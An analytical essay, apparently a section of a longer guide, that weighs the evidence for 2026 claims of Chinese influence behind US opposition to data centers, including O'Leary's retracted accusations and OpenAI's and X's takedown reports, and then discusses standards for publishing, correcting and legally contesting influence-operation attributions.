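Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and a star of the television show *Shark Tank*, planned a 40,000-acre data center campus called Stratos in Box Elder County, Utah. Local officials approved it in early May 2026 despite protests. O'Leary then claimed that more than 90 percent of the protesters were paid and had come by bus, some from other states. He gave no evidence, and the Salt Lake Tribune disputed the claim in its reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

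On May 11 he told Fox Business that his data scientists had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. He repeated the accusation in at least ten media appearances, according to the court complaint that Alliance for a Better Utah (2026) and others later filed.

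NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that O'Leary said his team had done a "deep dig into the IP addresses". But outsiders can't see the addresses from which people log in to social media, and a website's address identifies only its server. According to FOX 13, he also promised "irrefutable" proof from Form 990, the annual return that American nonprofits file with the tax authorities. The public copy usually leaves out donors' names, and a private consultancy like Elevate doesn't file one. When NPR checked the Alliance's tax documents, it found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in each of the previous ten years. That is too little to include the millions of dollars that, according to the Alliance, O'Leary said China was sending. The complaint adds that a chart he held up on television as proof did not mention China.

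On June 25, after the groups threatened legal action, O'Leary wrote that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded either group or the three people he had named. Several Fox hosts apologized on air, according to TechSpot's *Fox apologizes after Mr. Wonderful accuses data center opponents of China ties*. The groups sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation anyway. In September the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that no "reasonable viewer" had taken the claims as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*). Taylor Knuth, the Alliance's former director, filed a second suit in October (Huntsman, 2026, *Another Utah Resident Sues Kevin O’Leary*).

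The Alliance does oppose the project, but openly. It has filed a separate lawsuit on behalf of five county residents who say officials didn't consult them properly.

### Congress and the trade groups

On June 4, three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by chairman Brett Guthrie, asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. Their letter cited "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. The evidence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, and Power the Future, which campaigns against environmental groups.

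Neither organization had established direct coordination between a foreign government and an American campaign. As *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) explains, they pointed to funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology. The Bitcoin Policy Institute implicated Senator Bernie Sanders partly because he had hosted a panel on the dangers of AI with two prominent professors from China, a standard that would also implicate many academic conferences on AI.

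Guthrie could have looked for the movement's origins in his own district. E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* reported that two of the Kentucky counties he represents had passed one-year moratoriums on data centers, and that a third had rejected a project after 3,000 people signed a petition. A petition is good evidence because an investigator can find the people who signed it.

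Meanwhile, pro-AI trade groups had been collecting posts by foreign accounts. They admitted to Axios that they couldn't say how many of the posts against data centers came from China or its proxies. The examples in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) are from South Asia, Africa and Poland, and two of them repeat American news. One Facebook page, "Indiana Life", had 44,000 followers and operated from Bangladesh.

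That is evidence of a foreign location and a misleading name, but not of Chinese direction. 404 Media found hundreds of similar pages, such as "Life in Texas" and "History of Wisconsin", and attributes them to grifters who turn whatever worries Americans into AI-generated images. Many of the pages posted the same picture of farmland with a message mowed into it, adapted for each state. A business that profits from attention would do this whether or not China cared about the subject. These pages also complicate the claim that foreign content had no audience, since 44,000 followers is far more than anyone has reported for a covert Chinese account in this dispute.

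### OpenAI's "Data Center Bandwagon"

Much better evidence appeared on June 10, in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it thought probably originated in China, and named their campaign "Data Center Bandwagon".

The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, but often asked for English comments written as if by Americans of various backgrounds. They used VPNs, since OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and asked for code to automate logins and manage replies on several platforms. Their main American subject was the "capacity auction", in which a regional grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available. They requested comic strips blaming data centers for the auction's rising price, and accounts on X posted these with links to real news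 stories.

The operators also used ChatGPT to edit their work reports. One report described how to build trustworthy personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and stop the platform from noticing that the accounts were connected.

These reports are the strongest evidence of deception and common direction (claims 1 and 2), because volunteers have little need for internal reports on evading Facebook. The language of the prompts and the use of VPNs are weaker evidence of the operators' location. The best clue to a connection with the Chinese state is the operators' other targets. They used the same accounts to request insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", and tried to harass other Chinese political commentators. Neither a commercial spammer nor an American opponent of data centers would have much reason to do that.

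OpenAI judged that the operators were probably on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It did not name the company or a province, and did not say that any client had ordered the posts about data centers. This is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered a campaign against data centers. The company may have chosen the subject itself. One of the work reports recommended using lifestyle and current-affairs content to establish new accounts, so complaints about electricity bills could have been practice, or a way to make the personas look American before using them for something else.

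OpenAI found no evidence of "meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters, "The debate existed already." OpenAI placed a second Chinese campaign, which criticized American tariffs, in Category One, the lowest on Nimmo's Breakout Scale, but it did not assign the data center campaign a category.

### Alethea's count of foreign media

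In July the New York Times reported the findings of Alethea, a company that analyzes online threats for its clients. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media from January to June. It also described covert Russian operations and AI-generated pages from Bangladesh, and called all this activity together a "three-layer structure".

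Seven hundred mentions in six months is about four a day across the state media of three countries. Alethea gives no comparable figure for other American disputes, so readers can't tell whether that is a lot. The word "structure" also implies more organization than the evidence supports, because Alethea doesn't show that the broadcasters were in contact with the people running the Bangladeshi pages. Alethea's clearest examples of fabrication, including a fake TechCrunch page that predicted an earthquake, concerned a data center in Armenia.

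Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, found that nearly all the examples translated, reposted or commented on work by American journalists and researchers. For instance, pro-Russian accounts shared thermal images that PBS filmed, and Chinese outlets repeated Reuters reporting on electricity costs. Alethea didn't dispute this, and replied that foreign actors often don't need to invent anything.

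That reply is reasonable for accounts that pose as American, since they deceive people about who is speaking even when the story they post is true. But Alethea's total of 700 includes only state media, and a Chinese state newspaper that publishes the same story under its own name isn't hiding who is speaking.

Alethea says that foreign states "did not create this grievance", and told Richards, "The analysis does not attempt to measure impact." Alethea's warning that foreign amplification could lead to stalled permits and radicalized opposition is therefore a guess.

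### X's 200,000 accounts

On August 27, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to its statement, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, about 200 of them (0.1 percent) had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". X did not identify the operators, explain the connection to China, say how many people saw the posts, or describe what the other accounts were doing. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes these omissions, although its full headline says the accounts were posting "to thousands of followers".

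DiResta asks whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or part of a much larger spam operation in which data centers were one subject. If only one in a thousand of the operation's accounts mentioned data centers, the operation probably had another purpose.

Others quickly made the accusation stronger. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, wrote that "the negative sentiment started with China". The Daily Wire wrote that bots were "prompting states like Maine to pass bans". An entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, repeated the attribution and added to it. According to the entry, *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), the accounts used ChatGPT to spread misinformation, and the database classes this as causing harm. X's statement had mentioned neither ChatGPT nor misinformation. Software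 wrote the entry, but a later reader could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

Darren Linvill, co-author of the Clemson study of AI-run accounts on X, searched a Clemson archive of suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag in one of X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had suspended the accounts after two or three posts each, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. So, as far as anyone outside the company can tell, X had largely stopped the campaign in January, months before announcing it in August.

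Linvill said that "no real humans" saw the posts, which goes slightly too far, because people can read a post without reacting to it. His sample of 59 accounts also may not represent all 200. They all came from an archive of suspended accounts, and accounts that X suspends quickly have little time to find an audience. OpenAI had also seen the operators use other hashtags. If the sample had been random and none of the 59 had any engagement, an investigator could be 95 percent confident that no more than eight of the 200 had any. Only X can determine how much engagement the remaining accounts received.

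Some of the posts in X's announcement had already appeared in OpenAI's report, and Linvill considers the two "very, very clearly connected", so they should count as one operation. X could have added independent evidence by publishing what its login records showed, but it didn't.

### Could the accounts have caused the backlash?

A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since February and March. In a YouGov survey that month, 47 percent said new data centers were bad for the country and 24 percent said they were good. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) cites both surveys and, despite its headline, calls the organic opposition "very real."

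The January posts are unlikely to have caused the rise in the Pennsylvania figures, because that rise is measured from a survey taken after the posts. The number of people involved makes it even less likely. Twelve percent of American adults is about 32 million people. If all 200 accounts had posted three times, each post would have had to change the minds of more than 50,000 people.

TNW counted protests in 42 states by July and more than 500 local moratoriums on data centers by August. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who froze data center construction in his state that month, said he had acted by "listening to and working with constituents" and that China had nothing to do with it. His statement is weaker evidence than the moratoriums, because few governors would admit that foreign propaganda had changed their policy.

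### The accusers' best case

The most defensible version of the accusation rests on China's motive rather than on 200 unpopular accounts. The motive is obvious, because China is competing with the United States in AI. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute argues that a chip shortage keeps China from building data centers as quickly as America does, so slowing American construction would help it catch up.

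There is also a precedent from 2022, when a pro-Chinese network used fake accounts to attack Lynas, an Australian mining company, over a planned rare earths plant in Texas. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant judged that the network aimed to damage companies challenging China's dominance in those metals. OpenAI sees a parallel with the attacks on AI companies.

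Investigators may also have caught only the clumsiest accounts. China could be more active on TikTok or Facebook, or could be secretly paying influencers. Linvill told NPR in June that he couldn't rule out such payments, though he saw little need for them when so many Americans already opposed data centers.

These arguments justify further investigation, but a motive and the possibility of undiscovered accounts don't show that China is responsible for much of the movement. Lyman himself says China is magnifying "an otherwise organic opposition movement". Senator Tom Cotton, who asked the Justice Department in June to investigate foreign influence, also wrote that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" (Office of Sen. Cotton, 2026).

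### Foreign money is a different accusation

The most serious allegations that remain concern funding. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's second report, from June, describes a national campaign led by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party. It calls the party the political arm of a network of groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American who lives in China. In July six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to examine whether such groups should register as foreign agents. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) cites a Fox News report that a grand jury was already investigating Singham's funding. In September two House Republicans urged the tax authorities to investigate nonprofits with alleged links to China (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

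Evidence about fake accounts can't support these allegations. A socialist who speaks at a county meeting under her own name is not an inauthentic account, whoever paid for her leaflets. Nor would a bank transfer to her party show who was running accounts on X. An investigator who wants to prove that a foreign government is using a group to oppose data centers needs to establish several things:

- The money came from that government or from someone acting for it. A donor's address in China doesn't show this, and neither does a donor's admiration for the Communist Party.
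- The money came with instructions or conditions. A grant made years earlier for another purpose is not payment for a campaign against data centers.
- The group changed what it did as a result. If it already opposed data centers, the money may have made it louder without directing it.

Bank records, grant agreements and private messages could show all of this, and a grand jury can subpoena them. But the existence of an investigation isn't evidence of what they contain.

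Proof against one group would not implicate most of the movement. Masley accepts that groups connected to the Party for Socialism and Liberation have helped block data centers in one or two places, alongside many angry residents. Critics of these groups have a fair complaint if the public doesn't know who pays for their organizing. But there have been 500 moratoriums, some of them in Republican counties where a socialist party has little influence.

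### What the accusers stood to gain

Nearly every accuser had a financial interest in the accusation being believed. OpenAI needs data centers, and so do the AI businesses of Elon Musk, who owns X. O'Leary was trying to build one. Alethea markets its research to organizations facing local opposition. TechNet, a technology industry lobby, called the evidence in the House letter "compelling". It represents companies that would benefit from faster construction. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest".

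An interest like this affects what a company looks for and chooses to publish, so its accusation alone is weak evidence, though the finding can still be true. The records behind the accusation are still useful if others can check them. Linvill partly checked X's claim using an archive that X didn't control. He confirmed that the accounts existed, but his results made them look much less important.

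It also matters whether a finding helps the company that publishes it. OpenAI would have had a better story if the campaign had fooled millions of Americans, so its statement that the posts drew little attention is more believable than a claim of great success would have been. X left out the reach figures, which made its announcement more alarming. O'Leary had the most direct interest and turned out to have no evidence.

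The movement's defenders also have interests. Food & Water Watch campaigns for moratoriums, so we would expect it to call the accusations "disingenuous" whether or not they were true. Its denial deserves little weight, but the petitions and county votes can be verified independently.

### Grading the seven claims

The grades in this table use the American intelligence agencies' terms for likelihood, with confidence given separately. They apply only to the network that OpenAI and X exposed.

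| Claim | Likelihood | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fake identity | Almost certain | High | Operators asked ChatGPT to write as Americans |
| 2. Common direction | Almost certain | High | Work reports and code for running many accounts |
| 3. Foreign location | Very likely | Moderate | Chinese prompts, work reports and dissident targets; the VPNs hid the exact location |
| 4. State direction | Roughly even | Low | Probable government clients, but no published order for these posts |
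| 5. Use of AI | Almost certain | High | OpenAI's own records |
| 6. Effect | Very unlikely | Moderate | No engagement on the accounts Linvill found; X hasn't published figures for the rest |
| 7. Dependence | Almost no chance | High | Opposition kept growing after the posts stopped, and was far larger than they could explain |

The grade for state direction is lower than many readers of OpenAI's report might expect, because the accusation has two uncertain parts. Suppose there is a 75 percent probability that the operators worked for a company with provincial government clients, and a 75 percent probability that, if so, one of those clients ordered the data center posts. The probability of both is 56 percent. The second 75 percent is little more than a guess, and a contract or a client's instructions could raise or lower it a lot.

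## Publishing, contesting and correcting an attribution

After grading the seven claims, an investigator must decide what to tell the public. Most people will read only a headline and a paragraph or two, and anyone named in them will have to deal with what readers conclude.

### Whether to publish at all

A platform can stop an operation without publicly accusing anyone. *Influence Operations Researchers Want Guidance on Best Practice* (Jackson, 2022) describes a June 2022 meeting at which about thirty leading investigators from research groups, platforms and governments compared their practices. They noted that investigators can share a finding privately with companies or governments able to act on it. This avoids what the participants called "perception hacking", in which the public becomes far more worried about an operation than the operation warrants.

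News of an operation can easily reach more people than the operation did. Suppose the fake accounts in the river town reached 2,000 people, and a million people read about their removal. If 2 percent of those readers conclude that foreigners invented the campaign against the smelter, 20,000 people will have a false belief about the residents, ten times as many as saw the fake posts.

Failing to warn the public can also do harm. During Canadian elections, a panel of senior civil servants decides whether to warn the public about interference. In 2021, false claims about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of Parliament, spread on WeChat and Chinese-language websites. Officials couldn't establish whether China had directed them, and the panel announced nothing. Chiu lost his seat, and leaks about Chinese interference later led to a public inquiry. Three weeks before the 2025 election, officials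 publicly described a WeChat campaign about Mark Carney, the prime minister.

Secret removals also prevent outsiders from discovering mistakes. For a network with almost no audience, a plain entry in a regular report is usually the best choice, because researchers can find it and few newspapers will give it a headline. An immediate announcement makes more sense if the accounts are deceiving many people about something urgent, such as where to vote, or are putting someone in danger. Either way, the investigator should warn the movement's organizers first, because they may recognize some of the accounts and reporters will soon be calling them.

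Some evidence is too weak to publish but good enough to pass on. Jackson's participants warned that several weak signals don't always add up to a strong one, and suggested giving such leads to trusted partners. They also admitted that investigators who need funding and attention may inflate their claims. It would help if someone not responsible for fundraising or publicity decided whether to publish.

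### Choosing the words

Three common wordings sound similar but require very different evidence:

| Wording | What it asserts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Actors based in X" | The operators were in that country | Login or device records, or other proof of location |
| "Individuals associated with Y" | The operators have some tie to an organization | Proof of the tie, and a description of it |
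| "Y acting for X" | The organization did the work for a government or client | Contracts, payments, instructions or planning records |

"Associated with" is the most troublesome phrase, because it could describe a chief executive or a former intern. In August 2022 Meta and Twitter removed a network that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Meta at first named only the country of origin, the United States, but in November it reported links to "individuals associated with the US military". That was a much more serious finding, but readers still couldn't tell whether these people were soldiers or contractors, or whether anyone senior had approved the work.

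The third wording appears in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which concerns 32 web domains from the Russian campaign Doppelganger. An FBI agent swore that several Russian companies had acted "under the direction and control of the Russian Presidential Administration". The agent cited one company's notes from strategy meetings with a senior official, Sergei Kiriyenko, and attached some of the company's internal records. An affidavit gives only one side's case, but a skeptic can read the exhibits and dispute what they mean.

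An attribution should describe real people whom an operation has used separately from those who ran it. Readers can tell from the word "duped" in PBS News' headline *Well-known right-wing influencers duped to work for covert Russian operation* (2024) that prosecutors were not accusing the commentators of knowing whom they worked for. The shorter phrase "Russian-funded influencers" would have been much more damaging to them.

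An attribution that involves a real cause should also state what the investigators did not find about the movement. "We found no evidence that the residents' association was involved" is ambiguous, because the investigators may have looked carefully or not at all. They could instead write, "We compared the accounts' login and payment records with the association's and found no connection." If they didn't check, they should write, "We did not investigate the association." Whichever statement applies belongs in the first paragraph, the part journalists are most likely to copy.

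### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "Beijing-Backed Bots Fuel Smelter Revolt". The platform's investigators traced thirty accounts to a marketing firm in Shenzhen but could not identify its client. The firm's employees wrote the posts with a chatbot and published them by hand. The posts drew 45 replies from outside the network, and the residents' association had 4,000 members two years before the first account opened.

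| Headline | What it asserts | What the investigators found | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beijing-Backed" | China's government directed or paid for the accounts | A firm in China, with an unknown client | "Chinese marketing firm" |
| "Bots" | Software did the posting | Employees did the posting | "Fake accounts" |
| "Fuel" | The accounts made the movement larger | 45 outside replies | "Joined" |
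| "Revolt" | The whole movement is the subject | Thirty accounts in a public argument | "Debate" |

The evidence would support the headline "Chinese Marketing Firm's 30 Fake Accounts Joined Smelter Debate". Some readers will still take "Chinese" to mean the government, so the article should begin: "The platform does not know who hired the firm. Residents had been campaigning against the smelter for two years before the accounts appeared."

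### What to disclose

Readers need enough information to check the finding, or at least to see which parts they have to take on trust. A good report says how many accounts there were, when they were created and when they posted, and includes examples that weren't chosen only for being alarming. It explains how the investigators found the first account and why they added each of the others. Reach figures should exclude the network's own likes and shares and include a comparison, such as the total number of posts on the same subject.

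Publishing the account names lets outsiders check whether each account belongs on the list, but it also exposes anyone the investigators included by mistake. Keeping the whole list secret is worse, because people wrongly included can't contest it, as happened with Hamilton 68's list. Investigators could publish the accounts they are most sure of and give the rest to independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

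Some evidence has to stay private. A company may withhold login records to protect users' privacy, or a detection signal because operators would learn to avoid it. Its report can still say what kind of evidence it has and which claim that evidence supports. "Login records show that one office ran the accounts; we have no payment records" tells readers a lot without helping the operator. Jackson's participants ranked financial documents and private planning chats among the most valuable evidence for identifying an actor. They ranked internet addresses and working hours lower, and a match with a known actor's political position lower still. A report that withholds its evidence should therefore say which of these kinds it has.

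The report should also disclose conflicts of interest, including who paid for the work and whether the accuser would benefit if people believed the accusation. A company that sells protection against influence operations should disclose that next to the finding, and so should a company that wants to build a project the accounts opposed.

### Scoring an attribution

In October 2020, before the American presidential election, DFRLab launched the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker, a public database of claims that foreign governments had interfered in American politics. Its researchers marked 18 statements about each claim as true or false, and the number marked true became its score. The statements fell into four groups:

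- Credibility concerned the accuser, including whether it had a financial interest in the result.
- Objectivity concerned the presentation, such as whether the wording was biased.
- Evidence concerned the support for the claim.
- Transparency concerned whether outsiders could see the data and methods.

The tracker also estimated how widely each accusation had spread, which is useful because a weak claim that millions have read needs checking more urgently than one nobody noticed.

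A high score did not mean a claim was true. A think tank could publish all its data and still blame the wrong country. A government that relied on secret intercepts would lose points for transparency even if it was right. Counting each statement equally also made some defects look less serious than they were. A claim that failed only one statement would score 17 out of 18, whether the fault was an emotive adjective or the lack of a crucial piece of evidence. The list works better as a set of questions to answer before publication than as a measure of how likely an accusation is to be true.

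### How outside review worked

In a 2022 survey cited by Jackson, nearly three-quarters of researchers reported some form of internal review before publishing, and 57 percent used outside reviewers. Government employees were the least likely to use either, perhaps because of secrecy. The workshop's participants thought reviewers should ask whether others could reproduce the findings, whether the assumptions were reasonable, and whether the team knew enough about the country concerned. They accepted that a private tip needs less review than a confident public accusation.

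After removing a network, platforms used to give its posts to independent researchers, and sometimes to the public, which allowed a more thorough check. The Stanford Internet Observatory was among the main recipients. DiResta, who worked there, counts more than 70 analyses of takedowns and coordinated operations between 2019 and 2024. The analyses covered networks linked to governments, political parties and public relations firms, including contractors with ties to the Pentagon.

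The researchers couldn't see logins or devices, but they could follow an operation across several sites. Their evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes didn't. Their work checked the accusations platforms made, but it didn't cover operations the platforms had missed.

The arrangement began to collapse soon after its last big release. Twitter shared its data on the six midterm election networks on October 26, 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company the next day. When Stanford and DFRLab published their analysis on November 1, Musk reposted a message promoting it. According to DiResta, such cooperation became politically toxic within months. The Washington Post reported in early 2024 that X had largely stopped sharing information with other companies about influence networks. Stanford's researchers also found that accounts Meta had already identified,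 including 81 linked to China, were still active on X.

DiResta attributes the observatory's closure in 2024 to political pressure. Stanford denied at the time that it was dismantling the observatory and said its work, including research on child safety, would continue under new leadership, but the program of takedown analysis ended.

### The censorship dispute

Critics called the observatory's work censorship mainly because of another project, the Election Integrity Partnership. During the 2020 election, the observatory and other research groups looked for false claims about voting and reported some to platforms. Many of the claims came from Americans using their own names. Republicans led by Representative Jim Jordan argued that government agencies were using the researchers to suppress speech the agencies could not constitutionally suppress themselves.

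DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replies that the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent it only 15 relevant tips, of which 13 mentioned foreign state media. The researchers passed nine to a platform, and the center didn't ask for anything to be removed in any of the tips. These figures are good evidence against the charge as it applies to that center, but they cover only a small part of the project. By the partnership's own count, platforms labeled, restricted or removed about 35 percent of the links it reported to them.

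The Supreme Court did not settle the question in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), because it ruled that the people suing over government contacts with platforms had not shown the kind of injury needed to bring the case. The critics still have a reasonable concern about tips, because someone whose post disappears can't see who reported it or answer the complaint. The concern applies much less to takedown analysis, in which researchers studied accounts that a platform had already removed. Critics attacked both practices together and helped end takedown analysis, which could have exposed wrongful removals.

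Opinion on exposing foreign operations has since shifted. DiResta notes that Sarah Rogers, the State Department official who had accused the center of censorship, welcomed X's announcement about Chinese accounts in August 2026. Days after Rogers released documents about the center, a contractor for the department advertised for researchers who could map bot networks and investigate foreign propaganda.

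### What outsiders can check in 2026

Outsiders can make some checks without a platform's cooperation. For example, they could examine part of X's claim using the Clemson archive of suspended accounts, but they never received the full list of accounts.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers the strongest remaining right of access to platform data. Article 40 requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since October 29, 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU, which include threats to elections and civic debate.

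In principle, this could let a university team examine a removed network without the platform choosing the team. It is less useful when an accusation is spreading quickly, because an application can take months and a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. A campaign aimed only at Americans may also fall outside the law. ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine extends these duties to OpenAI, but it's unclear whether researchers could use them to see an influence operator's prompts.

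Enforcement has begun. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Contacting the accused and correcting mistakes

Before publishing, investigators should contact the people and organizations they intend to name. The message should set out the specific claims and the main evidence for each, and allow enough time for a reply. Investigators can save the evidence before making contact, in case the accounts disappear. They should find contact details independently, because a message to a suspicious account may reach only the impostor. If nobody answers, the report can say so without treating silence as a confession.

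The EU's website EUvsDisinfo listed articles from three Dutch news outlets as pro-Kremlin disinformation. The outlets sued in early 2018 and dropped the case after the EU removed the entries. Calling each editor before listing the articles would have been much less trouble.

A correction should identify which of the seven claims has changed. If payment records show that a private client hired the Shenzhen firm, the platform should withdraw any suggestion of state direction but still say that the accounts were fake. It should keep the original text available with a dated explanation, so readers can see what was wrong.

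Some corrections leave the accused little better off. In November 2016 the Washington Post reported on an anonymous group, PropOrNot, that had listed more than 200 websites as outlets for Russian propaganda, including independent American sites on the left and right. After several sites objected, the newspaper added a note saying that it did not vouch for the group's findings about any individual site, but it did not establish whether the accusations were true.

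Corrections rarely spread as far as accusations, so the publisher has to find where the claim was repeated. It can send the correction to every outlet and organization that repeated the claim, post it from the same accounts it used for the announcement, and search for remaining copies a month later. It should also ask the maintainers of databases of past operations to correct their entries.

### Defamation

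People falsely named in an attribution can sue for defamation. In the United States, public officials and public figures must prove that the accuser knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private person usually has to prove only negligence to win compensation. O'Leary issued a retraction after a threat of legal action, which suggests that defamation law can work when the accused are identifiable and can afford lawyers.

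Defamation law protects a movement far less than a named organization. A plaintiff has to show that the statement was about them, and courts seldom accept this when the statement concerns a large group. "Alliance for a Better Utah works for China" can therefore lead to a lawsuit, while "China is behind the protests" usually can't, even though it discredits many more people. Members of Congress also can't be sued for anything they say in debate.

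English law is stricter with publishers in some respects, and one case shows why an accuser should revisit old claims. In a 2019 talk, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr accused Arron Banks, a major funder of the campaign for Brexit, of lying about a covert relationship with the Russian government. The High Court found that she had at first reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. That defense ended in April 2020, after the Electoral Commission accepted an investigation that had found no evidence of crimes by Banks. The talk stayed online, on a website she did not control, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal held her liable for the harm it caused after that date. Banks received £35,000.

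### How EU courts review sanctions

EU sanctions can freeze a person's money or take a broadcaster off the air, so their targets can ask the EU courts in Luxembourg to examine the evidence. Since a 2013 judgment in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman accused of financing terrorism, judges have required at least one of the stated reasons to have a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The burden of proof is on the EU. If officials withhold evidence from the target for security reasons, the court can examine it and decide whether the secrecy is justified.

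This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and public sources can meet it. RT France, the French branch of the Russian state broadcaster, challenged its ban in 2022. The General Court accepted that Russia financed and controlled the channel, and that its broadcasts had supported the invasion of Ukraine. It also ruled that the EU did not have to hear RT France before imposing the ban because the situation was urgent.

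Control was relatively easy to show for a state broadcaster, but the court was less willing to accept a connection that was only personal. In 2023 it annulled sanctions on Violetta Prigozhina, the mother of the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, because the EU had relied on their family relationship and she no longer owned the company the EU had linked to her.

Standards of attribution are harder to apply to commentators. In December 2025 the EU sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel, describing him as a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda. The important evidence in such cases is anything besides the person's arguments that connects them to a foreign government.

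### American foreign-agent law

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. According to King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century*, they must register within ten days, report every six months, label the material they distribute and send the department copies within 48 hours. A foreign principal can be a company or private individual as well as a government, so registration does not mean that someone is a spy or works for a state.

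A second law, Section 951 of the federal criminal code, covers people who act under the direction or control of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors generally use it for conduct closer to espionage.

Neither law makes it a crime to agree with a foreign government. FARA applies to someone who acts at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal. "Request" is broad, but in 1982 a federal appeals court said that a foreign leader's general appeal to the American public would not make everyone who responded an agent.

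Advocacy groups have long worried that the department reads the law too broadly. Axios' *Nonprofits sound alarm on DOJ foreign agent rule* (2022) describes a joint warning from groups that rarely agree: the American Civil Liberties Union, an environmental group and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. According to Reason (2026), the department once required an American church to register for bringing foreign congregants to an anti-abortion march.

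Recent policy has both restricted and encouraged prosecutions. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the two laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, according to the law firm Saul Ewing (2026). In September President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence. It directed investigators to consider FARA charges against Americans with "close ties to foreign governments, agents, citizens, foundations, or influence networks", according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). "Close ties" is even vaguer than "associated with" and could describe a professor with a grant from a foreign foundation.

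### The Justice Department's September 2026 notice

On September 16, 2026, the Justice Department issued a press release about unregistered foreign agents. The law firm Wiley quotes it at length in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). The release acknowledges First Amendment freedoms and says the two laws it covers apply to someone who "acts in the United States as an agent" for a foreign government or other foreign principal. It says the laws are meant to stop foreign governments from using undisclosed agents, false affiliations or covert funding to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings".

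The notice also warns citizens and noncitizens of "criminal liability", mentions "public demonstrations", and refers to activity that furthers "the propaganda or other goals" of a foreign power. These phrases alarmed activists. In *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, Klippenstein (2026) interprets them as ordering anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals at a protest to notify the government. This interpretation leaves out the condition that the person must be an agent.

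The People's Forum, a left-wing group in New York, made a similar objection in a letter that appears in Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026). The group argued that the department was creating a pretext to investigate people who oppose the war with Iran or the blockade of Cuba, because foreign governments also oppose those policies. House Republicans had subpoenaed the group a few weeks earlier, so it has a direct interest in the dispute.

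The objection overstates the law, since a protester who has no arrangement with a foreign principal has nothing to register, but it is more persuasive about the notice's possible effects. An investigation can drain a small group's savings and drive away its donors even if nobody is charged, and a volunteer who reads "public demonstrations" beside "criminal liability" may decide to stay at home. The department could have prevented much of this by adding one sentence saying that independently agreeing with a foreign government is lawful and requires no registration.

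Klippenstein connects the notice to data centers mainly through its timing. Two days earlier, Trump had described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, and warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. Senator Cotton had also complained in June that nobody in the network he wanted investigated had faced FARA charges. But Klippenstein acknowledges that the notice doesn't mention a particular protest. The timing is a good reason to ask the department whom it had in mind, but it is weak evidence for a headline about what federal officials think of AI's critics.

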